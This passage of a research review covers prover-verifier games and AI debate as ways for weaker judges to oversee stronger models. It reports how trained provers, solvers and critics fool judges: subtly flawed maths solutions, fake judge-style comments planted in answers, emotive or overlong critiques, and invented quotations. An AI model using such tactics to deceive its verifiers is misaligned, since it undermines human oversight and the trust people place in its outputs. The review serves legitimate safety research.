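Radhakrishnan's co-trained judge learned for only 50 steps, and nobody then trained a new debater to beat the finished judge. Prover-verifier games come closer to that test. In these experiments, researchers repeatedly retrain a weak model, the verifier, while a stronger model, the prover, learns to make it accept wrong answers. Later verifiers usually take longer to fool. Few of the experiments report how many wrong answers the verifiers accept, so it is much less clear whether that number falls.

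### Two aims for a verifier

In the usual version of the game, the verifier reads a question and one prover's case for an answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. The verifier never sees an opposing case, so the game resembles consultancy more than debate. The verifier learns from correct answers.

The game comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak but trustworthy verifier checks the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy prover. The theory sets two aims. *Completeness* means that a suitable prover can get the verifier to accept any right answer, so the share of right answers accepted, $t$, must be near 1 with a good prover. *Soundness* means that no prover can get it to accept a wrong answer, so the false acceptance rate, $f$, must be near 0 with the worst prover.

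A verifier needs both completeness and soundness, because it could be complete just by accepting everything or sound just by rejecting everything. Soundness is much harder to test because it covers every possible prover, including those nobody has built. An experiment can refute soundness by finding a prover that fools the verifier, but can never establish it.

### Why the verifier should commit first

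*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for neural networks. The prover sends one message and always argues for "yes". If the verifier assigns probability $p$ to "yes", the prover's loss is $-\ln p$. The verifier has the same loss when the correct answer is yes, so the two cooperate, but its loss is $-\ln(1-p)$ when the correct answer is no, so they compete.

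The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits and the verifier then works out how far to trust each message. Half of the claims are true. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier always says 50% and the prover's loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Now suppose the prover sends two messages equally often, and claims are true 90% of the time after one and 10% after the other. The verifier says 90% or 10%, and the prover's average loss is

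$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-\ln 0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\ln 0.1) \approx 1.20.$$

The prover does better by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true.

If the verifier commits first, it can adopt a strict rule, such as accepting only proofs it can check. The prover then gains nothing from vagueness and does best by sending a real proof whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues prove that, in their model, every equilibrium of this version is complete and sound, provided the verifier commits before it sees the question. If it saw the question first, it could commit to answering "yes" or "no" and ignore the prover.

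When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, a good protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is an outcome where the verifier ignores the prover. Neither can improve on that outcome alone, because a useful message has no effect on a verifier that ignores it. George's judges may have got stuck in a similar way when many of their training debates came from weak debaters.

Frankel and Kartik's model of manipulable data supports similar advice, since their decision-maker also did better by committing to a rule than by repeatedly re-estimating it. Committing first means that training should choose a verifier by how well it does after the prover has adapted to it, and the verifier can still keep learning.

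*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the guarantee can fail without some of the restrictions in Anil and colleagues' model. The paper recovers the guarantee in a game where the verifier can ask questions over several rounds and minimises its worst-case error instead of its average error. Neither condition is easy to arrange with large models, so experimenters usually alternate between training the verifier and the prover and hope for a similar result.

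Anil and colleagues warn against judging such training by the verifier's accuracy, because the verifier may have learned to rely on an irrelevant feature of the prover's messages that happens to accompany wrong answers. They therefore froze the trained verifier and attacked it by continuing to train the prover and by directly optimising individual messages.

In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign, but it could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send coordinates. If there was no blue plus, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected the claim. The verifier was then frozen and attacked with a retrained prover and, separately, with optimised messages. It still accepted every true claim under both attacks, and it rejected every false claim in the first and 99% in the second. A verifier trained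 with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

(Anil and colleagues sometimes label these rejection figures "precision". Precision can't be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim, so the figures must be specificity, the share of false claims rejected, as the captions call them.)

The cooperative verifier learned to agree with its prover because its training included no wrong arguments. But the task is unusually easy for the verifier trained on false claims, because that verifier can tell whether a claim is true by checking a few pixels.

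### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's use of the game with language models from the GPT-4 family. A single prover model wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems in one of two roles, "helpful" or "sneaky", set by the prompt. The sneaky role was to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

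Each round had two phases.

1. Kirchner and colleagues trained a verifier on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. Half of each prover's solutions were right and half were wrong.
2. They froze the verifier and trained the prover with reinforcement learning. The helpful role earned reward for right solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky role for wrong ones.

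They then restarted both models from their original weights and added the new prover's solutions to the next verifier's training data. Each verifier received the same amount of data and training, so if a later one is harder to fool, the cause must be the new solutions in its data rather than longer training.

The verifier gives each solution $z$ a score $V(z)$. Training maximises

$$\log \sigma\big(V(z_{\text{right}}) - V(z_{\text{wrong}})\big),$$

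where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. A second term keeps the scores close to zero.

A prover gets a reward of −1 if its solution scores below the average for that problem and role. A solution that scores 0.5 above the average gets +0.5 if it suits the role and −0.5 if it doesn't. A sneaky prover therefore loses less by writing a convincing correct solution than by writing an unconvincing wrong one. This encourages the prover to learn to be convincing before it learns to be reliably right or wrong.

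In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones, or higher. If the two sets of scores had the same distribution, the verifier would accept equal shares of both at any cut-off, and $t - f$ would be zero. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to match the helpful prover's scores.

### Do later verifiers resist new provers?

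The slowdown alone doesn't show that the verifier improved, because the two roles share weights and training for one could hold back the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new provers, with only the sneaky role or with no role, against the verifiers from each round. They counted the reinforcement-learning steps each new prover needed to find an exploit, but did not report a false acceptance rate.

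The attackers had different rewards. One kept the reward from the main training, and another received the verifier's score for a wrong solution and a fixed penalty for a right one. These two counted as successful when at least 95% of their solutions were wrong and scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's right solutions from the same round. A third received only the verifier's score, whether its solutions were right or wrong, and counted as successful when its accuracy fell below 20%.

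All three attacks generally took longer against later verifiers. The verifier's size made a large difference.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | What happened over the rounds |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks still found exploits until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack found an exploit after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
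| Same size | The verifier did not become more robust |

These attackers were new, so the later verifiers had not just learned to reject solutions they had already seen. But the attackers were similar to the provers used in training, because they started from the same original model and solved the same kind of problem. They also found no exploit in the later verifiers within 8,000 steps, but a longer attack might.

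The success criterion causes another problem. The first two attackers had to reach the score of the helpful prover's correct solutions, which may have risen as that prover became more convincing. An attacker could then need more steps even if the verifier hadn't become better at spotting errors. The third attack doesn't have this problem, and it also became harder.

A separate experiment gives clearer evidence that resistance to one attack may not extend to others. Kirchner and colleagues trained both verifiers and provers with the third reward throughout, so nobody told the prover to be right or wrong. Most of these verifiers became harder for an attacker using that reward to exploit. Against the other two attackers, they improved in some rounds but not in others.

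Kirchner and colleagues also had each verifier choose the best solution from an equal mix of right and wrong ones. Later verifiers chose a right one more often, but each verifier judged solutions from its own round's helpful prover, and those solutions may have become easier to judge over the rounds. The wrong solutions were also the helpful prover's honest mistakes, so the test provides little evidence of how well verifiers detect deliberate deception.

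### Learning who wrote the solution

The helpful prover's solutions are usually right and the sneaky prover's are usually wrong. A verifier could therefore score well by recognising which prover wrote a solution, without checking the maths. This shortcut is the closest these experiments come to a judge deferring to a trusted speaker.

Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They scored it by the chance that it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, where 0.5 means guessing. The score was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 in the last. The sneaky prover had apparently learned to write like the helpful one, so the verifier could no longer rely on simple differences in style.

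When the reward gave a fixed penalty for solutions that didn't suit the prover's role, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart. Verifiers trained this way did not become steadily harder to fool either. The sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in round 3 than in round 1, and the number didn't start rising again until round 5.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier learns nothing about correctness from solutions with an obvious style. The comparison supports this, though the two rewards differ in other ways and the researchers did not fully tune the second. Their idea also helps explain how retraining could fail to stop deference. If every wrong answer comes in a recognisable style, a verifier can keep getting better at recognising that style until a prover drops it.

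### What happened to people

The verifier was meant to stand in for a human checker, so Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge the solutions. In the main study, 75 people made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution. Each person saw balanced numbers of right and wrong solutions. The researchers excluded the four people who did no better than chance from the analysis.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems. When Kirchner and colleagues instead trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately.

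The study left out problems for which a prover produced only right or only wrong solutions, about a third of the problems in each round. The improvement therefore applies to problems for which the prover produced both right and wrong solutions.

By contrast, people judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately as the rounds went on. Two published solutions show how its errors changed. Early in round 1, it answered a question about unsold lemonade by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". Late in round 3, it used the correct method to split the price of paint between two flatmates, but it divided 1,150 square feet by 400 and got 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and answered that each flatmate should pay $100 instead of $75.

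The evidence for this decline is weaker than it appears from the abstract. It comes from a pilot with only 10 people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice would have hidden some of the decline, and fatigue would have exaggerated it. Still, a small verifier can become more robust while its opponent gets better at fooling people, and a graph of only the verifier's progress would not show the opponent's improvement.

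### Debate compared with other games

Hammond and Adam-Day compared debate with several prover-verifier games and found that the judge gained little from debate. Both the verifier and the provers learned in every game, so this is one of the few comparisons in which a debate judge was trained repeatedly alongside its debaters.

The first task was to decide whether two small graphs (networks of points and links) had the same structure. The provers and verifier were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The verifier had fewer layers than the provers, so it could not solve the task alone. In a game with one prover and several rounds of questions, it came close to perfect accuracy on matching graphs. Debate did not improve its performance.

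Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this result mostly to the task. The verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover can consistently find it, that is good evidence that the graphs match. This strategy is simple to learn with one prover but harder with two.

The second task was to decide whether a Python program was correct. The dataset had 4,877 programming questions, each with one correct program and one with a subtle bug inserted by GPT-4o-mini. Half of the bugs took seven character edits or fewer. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. In the debate version, one prover argued for accepting the program and the other for rejecting it, and the verifier questioned both.

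In each of eight training rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on the past exchanges in which that model had earned a reward. For the verifier, these were the exchanges that ended in a correct verdict.

Every format made the verifier modestly more accurate than one trained without provers. The largest gains, about 11%, came from the two formats in which the provers all argued for acceptance and answered several rounds of questions. Debate did worse mainly because the verifier rejected too many correct programs.

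Rejecting too much is the opposite of the deference seen in consultancy. A verifier that does this can have a low false acceptance rate without being good at finding bugs. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that the prover arguing for rejection only has to name one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. Training then made the bias worse, because a verifier that rarely accepts programs gets most of its rewards from rejecting them and so learns mostly from examples of rejection.

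The verifier's questions may have added to the problem. In one published debate held after training, it asked the prover defending the program about cases where the program might fail. That prover named a possible flaw, and the verifier rejected the program.

As a remedy, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdicts in the training data with the correct ones, for 80% of the exchanges at first and then for a share that fell to zero over the rounds. The verifier then became less reluctant to accept programs, and its accuracy with debate improved.

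They also measured worst-case performance by running each test example ten times and counting the examples the verifier got wrong every time. Most formats did much better than the verifier alone. Under ordinary training, the format with two provers on the same side did best. Correcting the verdicts improved every format, and debate did particularly well.

But this measure can also improve if the verifier becomes more erratic. A verifier that decided by coin toss would get all ten runs wrong on only about 0.1% of examples, a nearly perfect score. For debate, average accuracy improved too, so randomness can't explain the whole gain. The measure also doesn't test soundness, because all ten runs use the same trained provers. Training a new debater against the finished verifier would be a much harder test.

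### The accuracy cost of legible answers

Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but was less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

Kim and Lee separate solving the problem from explaining the solution. They first train a solver to get the right answer, then freeze it. A "faithful" translator learns to rewrite the solver's work in a form the verifier accepts, without changing the answer. A "sneaky" translator, which also sees the correct answer, learns to defend a wrong one. The verifier trains on solutions from both translators.

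The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the faithful translator's final answers were right on 56.9%. The ordinary game reached only 22.3% in Kim and Lee's own reproduction. They used much weaker models than OpenAI and changed several details, so the gap may be due as much to their version of the ordinary game as to the game itself.

The verifier seems to have become more robust, since the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee did not have people check the translations. They say the faithful ones generally became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples casts doubt on whether the shorter translations were clearer.

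In that example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent altogether. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated 126 books for today and then answered 168, without showing that it had added 42. The sneaky translator showed nearly the same working and answered 126. A verifier can tell the two apart only by doing the missing addition itself or by relying on something other than the argument. The decoupled game preserves accuracy, but its explanations haven't been shown to be easy to check.

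### Newer verifiers and their opponents

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to check individual steps of a solution, against a "sneaky generator" that turned correct steps into wrong ones. To confirm that an altered step was wrong, they had a solver finish the problem many times from both the original step and the altered one. They counted the altered step as wrong only if the solver succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version.

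After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a set of solutions with human-labelled errors, and from 71.0% to 75.8% on a second set. The gain carries over to ordinary errors that nobody designed to fool the critic, but these results don't show how the critic would do against a new sneaky generator.

Chen and colleagues also found that evenly matched opponents helped. The generator started out weaker than the critic and fell further behind after one round, so they paired the updated generator with the original critic to produce the data for the second round. The critic then improved further. A judge that gets too far ahead of its debaters may similarly stop learning much from them.

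In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a step checker against both current and earlier generators so that it would still catch the earlier ones' deceptive steps. When it guided other models through maths problems, their accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing checker. This is useful in practice, but it measures the solvers' success, not the share of deceptive steps the checker accepted.

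*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compares a continually trained verifier with a frozen one, a comparison the joint debate run lacked. As the model writing the solutions improved, the frozen verifier made more errors, while the continually trained one made fewer. But the comparison combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so the continually trained verifier could have accepted more wrong answers and still made fewer errors overall. The model writing the solutions also wasn't instructed to fool the verifier.

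The clearest figures for an actual false acceptance rate come from a verifier that was not retrained. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the correct answer to each of 198 difficult science questions but argued for a wrong one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, the rate was 9.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

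These rates were measured against a prover that only followed a prompt and never learned from the verifier's decisions. Kirchner and colleagues' early verifiers failed because their provers did learn from the verifiers' decisions. A low false acceptance rate against a prover prompted to lie is therefore only a baseline for measuring how quickly a trained prover can raise it.

More questioning may not help a verifier that doesn't understand the subject, because it will probably miss the same error in every round. If the rounds were independent, a false claim that survives each one with probability $q$ would survive $T$ rounds with probability $q^T$, which is about 3% for five rounds at $q = 0.5$. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), the verifier's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

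### From one speaker to two

Kirchner and colleagues' training schedule would transfer easily to debate. Researchers could restart the judge each round, train it on debates from all earlier rounds, and then train a new dishonest debater against it. They could hold the honest debater fixed and count how many training steps the dishonest one needs to win half the debates. This would test whether the judge had become harder to fool or only adapted to its training partners.

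The problem of recognisable styles also applies to debate, since Radhakrishnan's and George's judges may have learned to spot signs that a debater was defending the wrong answer. A judge could spot such signs even more easily than a verifier, because it sees both speeches together while a verifier reads only one.

The judge's size may also matter. Radhakrishnan's judge and debaters were all built on Claude 2, and Kirchner and colleagues found that the verifier did not become more robust when it was as large as the prover. They suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result. If they are right, a judge smaller than the debaters might gain more from repeated training than Radhakrishnan's did.

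The rewards are less similar to those in debate. A helpful prover earns reward for being right, so the experimenters need correct answers to train both the prover and the verifier. Debaters learn only from the judge's verdict, so better solutions from the helpful prover don't show that honest debaters would improve in the same way.

The bias towards rejection that Hammond and Adam-Day found would also take a different form in most debates. When two debaters defend different answers to a question about a story, neither has the easier job of finding a single bug. The judge can't reject both answers, so it can't avoid a wrong one just by being sceptical of both.

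Soundness itself changes when there are two speakers. For a wrong answer, a verifier has to reject every argument $s$ that a prover could make:

$$\forall s:\; V(s) = \text{reject}.$$

A debate judge only needs some honest strategy $h$ that beats every dishonest strategy $d$:

$$\exists h\, \forall d:\; J(h,d) = \text{honest side}.$$

The second condition is easier for the judge to meet, because an opponent can point out errors that the judge would miss alone. But the opponent must be able to find and explain those errors. A judge that meets this condition could still accept almost any argument when only one side argues, as Hildebrandt and colleagues' judge partly did when they removed one of its two agents.

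## Debaters trained against a judge that never learns

In several experiments from 2026, models were trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen language-model judge. Models trained without an opponent learned to get the judge to accept more wrong answers. With a trained critic, the judge sometimes began to reject right answers instead, and at other times continued to judge well. The outcome seems to have depended largely on the limits that experimenters put on the critic.

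The experimenters used maths problems. Except in control runs, they used the correct answers only to measure how often the judge was wrong, not for training.

### Without an opponent, the judge accepts more wrong answers

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen models to solve grade-school maths problems. A frozen judge read each solution, and its confidence in the final answer was the solver's reward. There was no critic, so the setup resembles consultancy, except that the solver chose its own answer.

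Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start, then tracked the share of wrong solutions it accepted. These are the results for the smaller solver, which has half a billion parameters.

| Frozen judge | Wrong solutions accepted, start | Wrong solutions accepted, steps 101–150 | Solver's accuracy, start | Solver's accuracy, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
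| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 45% | 91% | 33% | 11% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge at first accepted a larger share of right solutions than of wrong ones, with a difference, $t-f$, of about 0.53. By the end, the difference could not have exceeded 0.14, even if the judge accepted every right solution.

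The wrong solutions were mostly fluent and ordinary. In one, the larger solver correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest Qwen judge accepted it. Wang's judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. A judge that redid the sum might well have caught the error.

As a control, Wang rewarded the same solvers for correct answers. The larger one improved by 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller one made no clear gain, staying at about 32%. The judge can therefore fully explain the smaller solver's collapse to 9%, but not its failure to improve.

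Wang also found that a solver can appear to learn when it has only become more consistent. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of randomly sampled solutions had risen by 13 percentage points for the smaller solver and 23 for the larger one, but the accuracy of the solvers' most likely answers had barely changed.

Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. Size alone didn't explain the differences between families, since a 7-billion-parameter judge from a third family, OLMo, ended up accepting 89% of wrong solutions. Each pairing had only two to four training runs.

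### A critic can make the judge reject right answers

An opponent who points out errors is the obvious remedy. Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment that added such an opponent, using competition problems from the MATH dataset. A single Qwen3-30B model learned to play both solver and critic. The frozen judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the original Qwen model.

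In the longest version of the MATH experiment, the solver proposed a solution, the critic responded, the solver replied, and the critic gave the final response. The solver's accuracy on new questions rose in every run, including the one without a critic. With the Llama judge, debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training on correct answers. With the Qwen judge, the runs were hard to tell apart.

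Meanwhile, after about 50 steps of the longest version, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also got worse, but more slowly and less severely.

The critic had learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language regardless of their quality. In the longest version, it would agree with the solver, then attack the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The Llama judge was deferring to the critic's tone. Readers could not detect this from the judge's false acceptance rate alone, because its new errors were mostly rejections.

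The accuracy results are only suggestive because they come from one training run per setting, and the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. The judge's decline is more convincing because it appeared with both judges and the transcripts show a likely cause.

### How the solver can improve while the judge gets worse

The solver kept improving even as the judge rejected more of its correct solutions, probably because of how training compares solutions. The solver attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that earn a higher reward than the average for that question.

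Suppose a share $x$ of the attempts is right, and the judge's acceptance earns a reward of 1 and its rejection 0. The average reward is $tx + f(1-x)$. On average, a right solution beats it by

$$t - \big[tx + f(1-x)\big] = (1-x)(t-f),$$

and a wrong one falls short by $x(t-f)$. A judge that becomes equally harsh towards right and wrong solutions therefore lowers the average without changing which solutions training favours.

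For example, suppose half of the solutions are right. A judge that accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones is correct 80% of the time, and a right solution gets 0.30 more reward than average. If the critic lowers those rates to 40% and 10%, the judge is correct 65% of the time, but a right solution still gets 0.15 more reward than average. The solver still learns to be right, though the signal is half as strong.

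This stops working when the critic wins nearly every debate, because $t$ and $f$ are then both close to zero and the solver gets almost no reward whatever it writes. It also fails if the solver finds a kind of wrong solution that the judge accepts more readily than a right one, as Wang's solvers seem to have done.

### Debate with short critiques

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation questions itself. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

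The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall, and the Matthews correlation between the verdicts and the truth steadily declined. The solver had learned to insert comments that looked as if the judge or the critic had written them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so its assessments changed entirely in response to what the solver wrote.

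With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| What the solver trained on | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts, no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdicts after debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues express the improvement as a share of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers:

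$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%.$$

That share is only a rough estimate. Combining the paper's margins of error for the three accuracies gives a 95% interval of very roughly 17% to 74%. The true interval is probably wider because the paper treats several attempts at the same question as independent, an assumption noted in its appendix. Training on correct answers was also run only once, compared with three times for the baseline and four for debate.

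Stable accuracy matters more than the 2-point difference, because people who use debate in practice won't have the correct answers needed to find the peak. If accuracy collapses after the peak, they won't know when to stop training.

Some of the stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seed, so they don't show how long the judge would have held up at the lower rate. Slower learning is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. Debate reached a higher peak, and both players seem to have largely stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, without the collapse seen in the baseline.

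The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, but this rarely won it a majority of the verdicts. It was instructed to confirm right solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, the reward had overridden this instruction and the critic rarely conceded. A critic instructed to argue against the solver behaved the same way. Similarly, solvers instructed to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others.

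When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw only one. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Arnesen and colleagues that reading two consultants together was nearly as good as debate, because those consultants had to defend different answers, while two attempts by one solver can contain the same mistake or trick.

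### Word limits and game balance

These results depended on keeping the critiques short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every question, because the judge favoured longer ones. By the argument above, the solver can learn almost nothing from playing against such a critic.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic in proportion to any excess. The runs were similar under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable.

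Their warning that debaters will exploit the judge by default is based on the runs without word limits. But the limits have a drawback, because a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. They also protect the judge without making it any better at resisting long critiques, so it would be as vulnerable as before if they were lifted after training.

### A weaker judge and one more turn

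To see whether debate helps more when the judge cannot solve the problem, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver exploited this weakened judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, the solver came close to the accuracy it reached with the standard judge and no reply. In preliminary runs, the extra turn did not help the standard judge.

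The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the weakened judge often believed the critic. When the solver was allowed to reply, it used capital letters and made accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics with the reply than without it.

Because the judge has both the problem and the solution, software could catch the invented quotations with an exact-match check like the one used in debates about hidden stories. The check wouldn't catch a false claim that quotes nothing.

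In another run, the experimenters told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The solver learned to ignore this instruction, but the critic kept inventing errors. The judge did worse than in ordinary debates, yet the solver's peak accuracy was about the same. As in the MATH experiment, debate can train a good solver and still produce unreliable verdicts.

### Why the critic did more damage in one experiment

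The MATH and Google DeepMind experiments are more alike than their headline results suggest. In both, a critic free to write at length learned to win by overwhelming the judge. The DeepMind team saw this early and added word limits. These limits are probably the most important difference between the two experiments, since DeepMind's preliminary runs lacked them and its later runs had them.

Kenton and colleagues emphasise a different explanation, that the MATH problems were too easy. The Qwen solver could already solve most of them, and the experimenters limited each turn to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an artificial handicap. Some of the solver's improvement may have come from learning to fit its work into that limit. The Qwen judge's verdicts were also nearly perfect from the start, so a critic could hardly improve them but could make them worse.

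The judge's ability probably mattered too. Flash Lite reasoned step by step through the solution and the critique, and it rejected quibbles that a weaker judge might have accepted. In the MATH experiment, the stronger judge also held up better than Llama.

Having the last word is less likely to explain the difference. The critic spoke last in the MATH experiment, but it also spoke last in DeepMind's standard debates, where the judge stayed reliable for much longer. However, speaking last may help the critic more when it can also write at length. A simple way to distinguish between these explanations would be to repeat the MATH experiment with only a 100-word limit added.

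### Does the critic have to learn?

Debate is meant to work because both sides improve together. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety group, tested whether a critic that improves is better than one that only follows a prompt. They used best-of-N selection in place of training, which let them strengthen each player separately.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and in some versions 20 replies to each critique. A weaker Qwen model judged every combination. If the judge's scores rank a solution $r$-th from the bottom among $N$, picking the best of $n$ random draws selects it with probability

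$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

The top solution of 50 therefore has a 2% chance of being drawn with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. The researchers selected critiques the same way, but picked those that hurt the solver most. They could then look up how often the selected solution was right.

On programming problems, solutions selected by the judge's score alone won more often but were less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. Giving the solver more thinking tokens did not match the gains from debate on the programming problems and puzzles, so those gains didn't come from extra text alone.

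Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than using an ordinary one, made no clear difference to the solver's accuracy. The main test had only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier with stronger selection, so Arcadia Alignment does not rule out a small benefit.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where using critics that did not train worked no better than the baseline without a critic, and sometimes worse. Both findings can be right, because best-of-N selection only chooses among outputs a model already produces, one question at a time. During training, a solver can gradually learn a trick that works against a particular critic on every question, and a critic that never changes can't adapt to it. Whether the critic needs to learn may therefore depend on how long the solver trains against it.

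### When the judge's errors are systematic

Systematic errors do more damage than random ones, and debaters can learn to cause them. The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats such errors in human judgment as a weak point of debate and discusses how better rules might partly compensate.

Even a few wrong verdicts can do disproportionate damage in theory. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* models debaters that have to work out the correct answers from the judge's verdicts alone. For any constant $d > 1$, there are problems that such debaters can learn with at most $d$ mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge errs in $k$ debates, they must make a number of mistakes on the order of $dk$. A learner that sees answers directly, $k$ of them wrong, can keep its mistakes to

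$$k + O\big(\sqrt{kL} + L\big),$$

where $L$ measures how hard the problem is to learn. With $d = L = 10$ and $k = 100$, and ignoring constant factors, that means about 1,000 mistakes from verdicts and about 140 from answers. The lower bound comes from problems built for the proof, so real debates may be far less sensitive.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests that using a diverse jury instead of a single judge may reduce the risk. The value of a jury depends on its members making different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, but only 70% if they all err on the same questions.

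*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also tested juries. When human votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, a gain only about 3 points larger than for single human judges. Debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of language model panels, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

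Discussion hurt some panels of identical models, where judges tended to adopt the majority view. In panels of three, 25.8% of minority judges with the right answer gave it up, while 17.7% of those with a wrong answer corrected it. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experimenters had given half of the model judges a false belief in advance, so these figures may not apply to errors models make on their own. The debaters didn't learn from the verdicts either, so we don't know how long a diverse panel would resist debaters trained to persuade it.

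### Would updating the judge have helped?

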